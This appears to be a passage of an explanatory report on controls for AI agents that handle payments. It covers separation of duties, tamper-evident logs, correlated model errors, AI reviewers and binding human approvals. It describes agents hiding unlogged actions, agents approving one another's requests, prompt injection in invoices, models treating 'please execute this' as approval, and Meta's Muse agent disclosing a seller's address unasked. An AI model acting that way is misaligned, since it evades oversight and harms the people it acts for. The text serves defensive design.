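The reviewer also has to know that the version in use is the one they approved. In Jing's system, software computes a digital fingerprint of the policy file and of the program that enforces it, and stores both fingerprints where the agent can't change them. If anyone changes either file, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. A company could do the same for an agent's instructions. Changing the language model also requires a review, since the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

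In advice on agents' permissions published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with an extra approval for actions such as deleting data or changing privileges. It describes how a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role for a task that only involves looking things up. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, someone adds broad write access and nobody revisits the decision. Microsoft also recommends analysing an agent's permissions together, because several reasonable roles can be dangerous in combination.

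Separating read and write roles applies least privilege, as with the extraction sub-agent that can read an invoice but not pay it. If Alice controls both roles, someone independent of her still needs to approve the payment.

A more detailed scheme comes from *Control 2.8*, part of a set of controls for financial firms that an individual publishes on GitHub. It assigns creating, reviewing, approving, deploying and configuring agents to five roles. A personal agent needs no separation of these roles, while a team's agent needs an approver who didn't create it. For agents that serve a whole enterprise or its customers, the creator, reviewer, approver and deployer must be four different people.

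*Control 2.8* also warns that many companies enforce such roles through user groups, so the restrictions may not apply to a program that logs in with its own credentials and belongs to no group. It recommends reviewing the permissions of such programs separately every quarter.

### Who keeps the log

Crundwell collected the city's mail, so she could decide which bank statements other people saw. An agent that keeps the only record of its actions can likewise decide which of them other people see. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) compares two situations. In the first, an agent takes two actions, each under a valid grant, and logs both. In the second, it also takes a third action without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor with only the log can't tell which situation occurred.

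If an independent gateway records every action, its log will include the third one, but that entry shows only that the action happened. To establish that nobody authorised it, the auditor also needs a complete record of grants, kept where the agent can't alter it. Likewise, a record that Ben approved "the invoice" doesn't show whether he approved a payment of €48,200 to the account ending in 4471.

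A company should therefore keep the gateway's log, the grants and the approvals where neither the agent nor Alice can change them. The bank's statement would show a payment that bypassed the gateway.

Microsoft recommends that each log entry record the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time, the user it acted for and a reference number that connects the steps across systems. It warns that a log of only the model's answers is useless to investigators.

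To make tampering visible, programmers often chain log entries together by including in each one a fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as its external auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that an outside auditor with such cryptographic proofs would detect any later change an operator made to a log of exceptions, but it infers this from the design and does not test it.

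Entries can also disappear by accident. In Jing's measurements, two programs writing to the log at the same time silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight programs lost 31.32%. Comparing the number of payments on the bank statement with the number in the log would reveal such gaps.

### What is binding and what is advice

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting. Many of these companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) *AS 2201* sets the rules that auditors must follow in that audit.

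The auditor must look for *material weaknesses*, which are faults in the controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. If the auditor finds even one, they can't call the company's controls effective, whether or not the accounts are correct. Among other things, the auditor examines how the company initiates, authorises, records and processes ledger entries, how much the process depends on IT, and what prevents managers from overriding the controls.

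This makes separation of duties an indirect requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley. *Control 2.8* lists it as something the law requires, but that is the control set's own interpretation. The audit tests whether a company's controls work as a whole. Separation is a common control, and the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents audit firms, lists it with approvals, reconciliations and reviews. Its absence can count against an organisation. In guidance outside Sarbanes-Oxley, the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives missing or inadequate separation in a significant account as an example of a possible control deficiency.

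If one agent held all five accounts-payable duties, an auditor would ask which other control would catch a significant error. A single €48,200 payment might be too small to matter in a large company's accounts, but the agent handles every supplier invoice.

Under *AS 2201*, an auditor also should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The same reasoning applies equally to Alice's checking agent, which would still be under her control even if it were very accurate.

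Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and to set up access rights that support the separation. According to the accompanying discussion, staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, and an organisation has to look at its systems together because violations can span several of them. If Alice enters invoices in one program and approves them in another, neither program's user list will show the conflict.

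AC-5 lets each organisation choose which duties to separate and doesn't mention AI agents. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* set out plans to adapt the control catalogue to AI, including a volume on single-agent and multi-agent systems.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| *AS 2201* | Binding on auditors who examine internal control under Sarbanes-Oxley |
| AC-5 | Binding on US federal agencies for all but their lowest-risk systems, and on bodies that adopt it |
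| Microsoft's July 2026 advice | Voluntary |
| *Control 2.8* | Voluntary |

Tarleton State University in Texas has adopted *AC-5* and requires separation of duties for its high-impact information resources. Its staff must keep and regularly review a list of everyone with administrative access. A private company not otherwise bound by AC-5 may still have to follow it if a customer writes it into a contract.

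### Too few people

Under the conflict table, each invoice needs at least four people. One person can both create suppliers and reconcile, but each of the other three duties needs a different person. If all four people can do any of the work, there are 24 ways to assign it, but there are none when one of them is on holiday. Adding agents doesn't add independent parties, because each agent belongs to one of the people already counted.

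Suppose a firm's office has only a director, Ruth, and a bookkeeper, Omar. Omar owns the agent that enters invoices, and Ruth approves payments. An outside accountant can both create suppliers and reconcile the accounts, since those duties don't conflict. The bank's software can release the payments. The firm then has four parties, provided that neither Ruth nor Omar can change the bank's approval settings alone.

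If the firm can't afford the accountant, it needs *compensating controls*, which reduce the risk in other ways. Ruth could get statements directly from the bank and review them each month, along with a list of new suppliers and changed bank accounts. The firm could also set a low payment limit. These controls are weaker, because a monthly review finds a bad payment after the money has gone, and Ruth would be reviewing payments she approved herself.

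*AS 2201* recognises that smaller, less complex companies may meet their control objectives differently from larger ones. It emphasises the risk of managers overriding controls, because senior managers in small companies do more of the work themselves. One example it gives of a safeguard is closer supervision by the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. In Ruth's firm, a non-executive director or a co-owner could review her approvals.

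Separation-of-duties rules can make a company less safe if they leave nobody available who is allowed to do a task. Nash and Poland describe a lunch break when the only authorised person in the office has already worked on the transaction. They write that staff will break the rules if the work can't continue, for example by "borrowing" passwords. A company can find many of these gaps in advance by checking its rules against the holiday rota, then name a deputy for each day when a task would have nobody allowed to do it.

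For the rest, Nash and Poland suggest having someone else repeat the entry and take responsibility for it. Suppose Ben entered an invoice and is now the only manager who can approve it. A colleague who may enter invoices, but not approve them, repeats the entry. Her name replaces Ben's on the invoice's label, and Ben can then approve the payment. She has to compare the entry with the invoice, or Ben will have both chosen the figures and approved them. An agent could repeat the entry instead, as long as Ben isn't one of the people behind it.

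## Can one AI agent check another?

Suppose Ben writes the instructions for his checking agent, and Alice can no longer edit them. Nobody is now behind both the preparation and the approval of the €48,200 payment, so the two agents satisfy the accountable-owner rule. Ben's agent could still approve every mistake that Alice's agent makes. A second party is a real check only if it meets three conditions:

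- *Independent information*: it can see evidence that the maker did not write or select.
- *Independent error*: it is usually right in the cases that the maker gets wrong.
- *Freedom from the maker*: the maker can't instruct it, replace it, switch it off or go around it.

Agentic CPA, a blog on accounting methods for AI agents, points out that Dixon's outside auditors missed the theft every year because they relied on records that Crundwell controlled rather than on independent information.

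Whether two AI agents meet the conditions depends on what they share:

| What the agents share | How a wrong payment gets through | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both mistake a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, for an invoice | Independent error |
| Context (the text each model works from) | The maker wrongly notes that the supplier has confirmed the price, and the checker relies on the note | Independent information |
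| Instructions | Both sets of instructions wrongly state that a supplier's prices exclude tax | Independent error |
| Owner | Alice changes the checker's instructions to let a friend's invoices through | Freedom from the maker |

A company can give the two agents different owners, separate contexts and separately written instructions. It is harder to stop them from making the same mistakes, which may happen even if they use different models.

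### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Say Alice's agent gets 2% of invoices wrong. If an independent checker misses 10% of those mistakes, the share of invoices that end in a wrong payment is

2% × 10% = 0.2%

If the checker misses 60% of them because it has the same blind spots as the maker, the share is

2% × 60% = 1.2%

An ordinary test might not show how well a checker catches an agent's own errors. A checker could catch 90% of the errors that an auditor plants in sample invoices but only 40% of the errors that Alice's agent makes. If the agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 invoices, the company would make 120 wrong payments, rather than the 20 it would expect from the test. The company should therefore test the checker on the agent's past mistakes.

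Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps. Suppose the checker misses all the blind spots and 10% of the other mistakes. If it misses 60% of mistakes overall, the blind spots must make up about 56% of the maker's mistakes. A second copy might catch most of the other mistakes that the first missed, but none of the blind spots, so the share of wrong payments falls only from 1.2% to 1.12%. If the checkers were independent, adding a second would cut the share from 0.2% to 0.02%.

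### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random picking would predict, though this is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

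Models from the same developer shared more mistakes than models from different developers, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. A company that buys its maker and checker from different suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

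More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. To measure this, researchers have to allow for the fact that good models often agree simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

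where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to take account of the models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models and found that similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers.

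Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which answer was better in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

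That correlation gives a rough idea of how such models would do as maker and checker. If two models each err at rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that one errs when the other has erred is

e + ρ × (1 − e)

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. For independent models it would be 8%. The pessimistic figure in the invoice example is therefore realistic for three of the strongest models tested, at least on this task of comparing two written answers. Checking an invoice is a different task, so a company would still have to measure its own agents. Hard questions alone don't seem to explain the result, because the correlation between leading models hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

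A weaker model's errors are less like the maker's, which could make it a better checker, but it also makes more of them. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) was only 0.07, but the small models chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time. A similar calculation suggests that a small model would miss about 45% of a leading model's mistakes, which is fewer than another leading model would miss. It would also wrongly reject about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, which is too many for an accounts department to accept.

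Taking a vote among many models does not solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three leading models, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the others outvoted it too often.

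People share mistakes too, though apparently fewer of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Judges that favour similar models

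Checking another agent's answer is a slightly different task from producing one. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine models as judges and 39 models answering 8,707 questions. The judges had to mark each written answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. The more similar models were often more accurate, which partly explains the higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

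In one case, a judge from the Qwen family of models marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67%. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues explain such results by noting that a judge that believes the same wrong answer will mark it as correct.

Later results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family. The bias may depend on the task, and nobody seems to have measured it on invoices.

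### What the checker should see

The blog Agentic CPA argues that context is the main thing to separate. An agent that has just processed an invoice still has that supplier's history and its own earlier conclusions in its context, so it will tend to confirm those conclusions. The blog suggests giving a second agent only the accounting rules, an image of the invoice and the first agent's entry. This is consistent with a finding by Tsui, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors in someone else's.

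The direct evidence that a fresh context helps is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then ran 900 reviews. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, the model that had written the material scored 28.6% when it reviewed it in a fresh session and 27.1% in its original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

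Changing the model made more difference. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original. Software decided which errors counted as found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

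Giving the checker a fresh context is still worthwhile for invoices, because it adds little overhead and keeps out the maker's unsupported notes. Like the payment system, the checker should look up the facts itself in the original invoice, the purchase order and the supplier directory, so that the maker can't choose the evidence the checker sees.

Separate contexts do not protect against prompt injection, because both agents would read any instructions hidden in the invoice's small print. The company could give the checker only extracted figures, such as the amount and account number, but then the checker couldn't judge whether the invoice makes sense. The checker's approval should therefore never be enough to override a fixed rule, such as the one that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier directory.

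### When agents approve one another's requests

The warning Jing quotes about agents approving their own requests comes from Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by a vendor of governance software. The post claims that people can't approve their own requests. In its example, one agent is allowed to draft payment instructions, another to validate their format, and a third to submit validated instructions. Each permission looks modest, but together they let the agents make payments, which nobody authorised them to do.

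For the €48,200 invoice, the drafting agent would enter the payment and send it to the validator. The validator would check that the account number has the right number of digits and mark the entry as valid. The submitting agent would then treat "valid" as permission to pay, even though none of the three agents had checked whether the company should make the payment.

Human checkers are not always independent, since a clerk can ask a friendly colleague to sign, but agents can make this problem much worse. A maker that can start other agents could start its own checker, write the checker's instructions, choose the documents it sees, and start another checker if the first one refused.

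Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, offer a useful test for whether an extra agent adds a check. Like Wu and colleagues, they look for the smallest group of parties that could complete an action. The new agent separates authority if it has to take part, but only copies another agent's authority if it could complete the action alone.

The test was applied to 599 actions by coding agents, such as deleting a file outside the project. In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the actions require both the main agent and a reviewer, which is the user in one mode and a language model in the other. In the "Full Access" mode, the main agent can perform all 599 alone. Helper agents that Codex starts have the same authority as the main agent, so starting more of them adds no checks. The test counts a reviewer as a separate party even if it runs on the same model as the main agent, so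 it doesn't measure whether the two would make the same mistakes.

To stop agents from approving one another's requests, the payment system should accept approvals only from parties on a list that the maker can't change. A message from another agent that "Ben has approved this" shouldn't count as approval. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes between passing on a claim that a payment was approved, which an agent may do, and being entitled to sign the approval. Kovrr also recommends that no agent that can propose payments should be able to delegate work to an agent that approves them.

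### A reviewer that can refuse but not authorise

Despite these weaknesses, an AI reviewer can catch problems that fixed rules miss. Suppose a supplier bills €4,820 for snow clearance in July. The invoice matches a purchase order, the account is in the directory and the amount is below the €5,000 limit, so the payment system would release the money without a manager's approval. An AI reviewer that reads the invoice could notice the date and question it. It could also read every invoice, including the hundreds of small ones that no manager sees.

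The company can get this benefit without relying on the reviewer's approval. The policy engine first applies the fixed rules, and the reviewer may then object to a payment but can't permit one that the rules refuse:

| Fixed rules | AI reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Either answer | Deny |
| Ask a manager | No objection | Ask a manager |
| Ask a manager | Objects | Ask a manager and show the objection |
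| Allow | No objection | Release |
| Allow | Objects | Hold the payment and ask a manager |

Under this arrangement, adding the reviewer can't cause the payment system to release anything it would otherwise have held. Even if a forger fools the reviewer completely, the company's fixed rules still apply. This holds only if the company doesn't loosen those rules because it trusts the reviewer.

Someone also has to decide which questions go to the fixed rules and which to the reviewer, and a language model seems to be a poor choice for this. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) collected about 22,000 judgements from four models on whether a fixed check could settle a given part of a rule. The models agreed on obvious cases but not on regulatory text. On the rules of a credit agent already in use, they made the same mistake, answering that a fixed check was enough when the rule needed judgement.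 Rhodes is mainly concerned with firms that have to enforce rules written by others, where the question comes up again for every action. A company with five payment conditions of its own can have its finance staff decide once which ones need a reviewer.

There is some evidence that combining fixed rules with an AI checker works. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested six agents with fixed rules alone and with rules plus an AI checker. To see whether the result depended on any one agent, the researchers repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different agent each time. Adding the checker reduced errors in all six analyses, and the reduction was statistically significant in five. The exception was the analysis that left out the agent running on the same model as the checker, where the estimated benefit was similar but less certain. This is only one experiment,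 and radiology is very different from accounts payable, so the result may not hold there.

The evidence against letting a model authorise actions is stronger. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to decide cases. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation.

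An AI reviewer that can only reject may still do harm by rejecting too much. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer tested, but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. At that rate, a reviewer checking 1,000 invoices, 980 of them correct, would hold 343 valid payments. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but was the only one to significantly improve accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 6.6 for self-review. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore measure its false rejections as well as the errors it catches.

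The reviewer's decisions may also vary between attempts. In Jing's test, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Suppose a reviewer objects to a particular wrong payment nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent. If the agent may submit the payment five times, the chance that the reviewer approves it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. When the reviewer objects, the payment system should therefore put a hold on the invoice itself, so that a new request doesn't trigger a new review and only a manager can lift the hold.

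## Can a human approval serve as the second key?

Only a finance manager can lift a hold that the AI reviewer puts on an invoice. The €48,200 payment needs a manager's approval even without a hold, because it is above the agent's limit. Ben, the manager, therefore holds the second of the two keys that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. His approval should show that someone with the right authority agreed to this payment, and his review should stop the payment if something is wrong with it. Software can establish very reliably that Ben agreed, but there is much less reason to expect him to notice a mistake.

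### Tying the approval to the payment

The payment system can tie Ben's approval to one exact payment in six steps:

1. It saves the payment that the agent has prepared, including the payee, the full account number, the amount, the currency, the invoice number and the payment reference.
2. It shows Ben the payee, account and amount from this saved version, not from the agent's summary.
3. It computes a *digest*, or digital fingerprint, of the saved version.
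4. It checks that Ben is a finance manager with a high enough limit, and that he isn't one of the people behind the preparation.
5. Ben confirms in a way that the agent can't imitate, such as a fingerprint scan on his own phone. The system stores his confirmation with the digest, the time and an expiry time.
6. When the agent asks for the release, the system computes the digest again, this time from the instruction it is about to send to the bank. It releases the money only if the two digests match.

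Suppose the agent changes the account after Ben's approval at 10:05 and asks for the release at 11:20 (the digests here are invented and shortened):

| | Approved at 10:05 | Requested at 11:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier | The supplier |
| Account | Ending in 4471 | Ending in 9020 |
| Amount | €48,200 | €48,200 |
| Digest | 7c1e… | b09a… |

The digests differ, so the payment system rejects the payment. If 9020 is a forger's account, the check against the supplier directory would also have stopped it. But if the supplier really has changed banks and Carla updated the directory at 10:30, the new account passes that check. Only the digest then shows that Ben approved a different account, so the system has to ask him again.

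Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, argues for the same rule with the example of an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. A face scan would still identify the right employee, but she never agreed to the new order.

The approver's authority can change too. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product manager describes a design in which the software checks that the approver still has authority over an approved request before carrying it out. If Ben moved to another department at 11:00, the payment would wait for his successor.

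The system must always write the fields in the same order and format before computing the digest, because "€48,200" and "48200.00 EUR" have different digests. It should also include a digest of the invoice image among those fields, or the agent could swap the document Ben looked at. A matching digest shows only that the payment hasn't changed since Ben approved it. If the agent misread the invoice and entered €84,200, and Ben approved that, the digests will still match.

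### Expiry and single use

An approval needs an expiry time because circumstances can change even if the payment doesn't. For example, the warehouse might send the goods back on Thursday. Tsipursky suggests that permission for a narrowly defined action might last five minutes. That limit would suit an action taken immediately after approval, such as deleting a database, but Ben's approval would have expired more than an hour before the agent requested the release. The company's policy allows seven days. This is reasonable for an invoice if the payment system repeats its other checks at the release, although a shorter period would leave less time for changes the checks don't cover.

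Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise the agent could pay the supplier on Tuesday and ask to release another €48,200 to the same account on Wednesday, and the second request would match everything Ben saw on the screen. Including the payment reference in the digest prevents this, because a new payment has a new reference. Simultaneous requests are a risk, as with aggregate limits, so the system should mark the approval as used in the same step as it sends the payment. A retry with the old reference needs no new approval.

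### A confirmation the agent can't produce

An agent that works in a web browser can click an "Approve" button as easily as a person can. The payment system can avoid this with an *out-of-band* request, which reaches the approver through a separate channel, usually a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out a standard for such requests, known as CIBA. For the invoice, it would work like this:

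1. The payment system asks the company's login server to contact Ben.
2. The server replies with an identifier for the request, which is practically impossible to guess, and an expiry time. It sends a prompt to Ben's phone.
3. Ben logs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. If he approves, the payment system exchanges the identifier for a token that confirms his answer. The identifier then stops working.

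In the standard's example, the request expires after 120 seconds. Ben would need longer to compare an invoice with a purchase order, but the standard allows the requesting program to ask for a different period.

The request can include a *binding message*, a short text such as "W4SCT" that appears both on the phone and on the screen where the transaction started. If the two match, the user knows the prompt belongs to that transaction. This helps a customer at a petrol pump, one of the situations the OpenID Foundation had in mind when it adapted CIBA for financial services. It helps Ben less, because the agent may have prepared the payment overnight and he has no second screen to compare. The prompt on his phone therefore has to show the payment itself.

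The requesting program should be the payment system and never the agent, because that program writes the binding message and an agent could describe a harmful payment in harmless words. Even an accurate message can leave out a detail the approver needs. IBM describes a product, built with Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico, that uses CIBA to ask a manager to "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". A prompt like that would look the same whether the money was going to account 4471 or account 9020.

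For the riskiest actions, the IBM product also requires the manager to tap a physical security key. A *passkey* works on a similar principle. Ben's phone holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it only after he unlocks it with a fingerprint, his face or a PIN. The payment system sends the phone a challenge, normally a random number, and the phone signs it. If the system computes the challenge from a random number and the payment's digest, the signature is valid only for this payment. (European payment rules require a comparable link between a customer's confirmation, the amount and the payee.)

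The passkey prompt usually names only the website, so Ben depends on the payment page for the details. He should read that page on a device that the agent doesn't control. Even then, his signature proves that he was present and confirmed this payment, but not that he read the page.

### How often people refuse

Coding agents provide some of the best data on approvals because they ask for so many. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

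To test whether people notice a harmful permission request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

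An automated check that uses a language model blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 it missed. If these figures held for payments, having Ben review the payments that the AI reviewer approved would stop very few additional errors.

There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to finance. Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces human approval with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, while a finance manager is accountable for the money. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. The drop during a session is probably more useful to a company. If something similar happens in finance, Ben will catch more errors with a few approvals a day than with sixty on the last Friday of the month.

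The earlier threshold for holding the €48,200, 0.083%, assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, as in the study, the threshold rises to about 0.61%, or one payment in 165.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the automated check let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but had treated something the user said earlier as consent. For instance, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Comparing digests avoids this problem because no model has to judge how far the consent extends.

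### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks than software companies do. Many require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. The hospital research here helps to show what happens when a second check becomes routine, although none of it concerns AI and nurses work under very different conditions from finance managers.

The measured benefit of double-checking medications is small and uncertain. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. Double-checking therefore meant 29% fewer errors, or about one error prevented per 1,160 double-checks, and the researchers questioned whether the difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial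 doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a later systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in that review had not established whether the nurses checked independently. The intensive-care study's own data, however, showed a 30% lower risk of omitted doses after a double-check.

People often skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid dose, the median participant performed one of the seven double-check items. The most commonly checked item was the dose, which 48% checked. The reasons listed in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. The review also warns that a signature for a completed check doesn't establish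 that the second nurse checked independently. Sometimes the first nurse reads out the answer and the second agrees.

Even a check that covers the faulty step can miss the fault. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could have caught before the drug reached the simulated patient, but double-checking caught none of them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

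### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, whose loan it administered. It instead sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan years early. Three people had reviewed the transaction under what the bank called a six-eye procedure. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval.

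Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, explains how all three missed it. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. Under the manual, they had to enter the internal account in three fields. They entered it in only one, which all three believed was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount.

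Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, after the bank had spent two years trying to recover the money.

The case shows the limits of both separation and binding, although it doesn't involve AI. The three reviewers were different people with different logins, but they shared one false belief about the software, just as two AI agents may share a blind spot. A digest would not have helped either, because the software did exactly what the three had entered and approved. They saw the settings but needed to see the result. A line reading "Total leaving the bank: $894 million" would have given each of them a good chance to stop the payment.

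### When the second person stands to gain

Citibank's reviewers were honest, but laboratory experiments on the four-eyes principle mostly study dishonesty, and they suggest that a second person can make it worse. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Schikora used a standard bribery game to compare people who decided alone with pairs who had to decide together. The pairs behaved more corruptly, and in their messages to each other, arguments about profit tended to displace concern for others.

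Weisel and Shalvi (2015) obtained a similar result with dice in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. The partner saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. Both earned money if the reports matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds. Matches became less common when one partner had less to gain.

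These were games for small sums, without an employer, an audit or an AI agent, and they don't measure whether people catch honest mistakes. But they give a company a reason to look at what its approvers gain from approving. If Ben's bonus depends on how quickly the department pays its suppliers, he and the people preparing the payments both benefit when he approves them quickly.

### When "always" covers too much

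Some people deal with frequent approval requests by giving permission in advance. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed all shell commands, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad.

An "always allow" permission can cover more than the user expects. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026. He had given it "always allow" permissions but expected it to check with him before it accepted an offer or shared his address. Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without asking him.

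The buyer arrived at about 9:15 in the evening, according to the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. At 9:27 an automatic message from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. (The screenshots show a listing price of CA$15, while Mint reports that Muse accepted $600.)

Meta reviewed the case and found "no breach of privacy controls", according to an executive quoted in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb said that when he went through the activity with Meta, he learned that his permission for Marketplace messages covered a reply template containing his address. He also said Meta planned to make the permission prompt clearer. Meta acknowledged a separate error, in which Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100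 less than his minimum price for another item.

Both sides have a point. Robb had allowed Muse to send messages, and it accepted the offer by sending one. But "yes, it's still available" and "yes, come to this address tonight" have very different consequences. Robb was thinking about those consequences, but his permission covered the tool that sends both messages. Separate permissions for answering questions, agreeing a price and disclosing an address would have matched what he expected.

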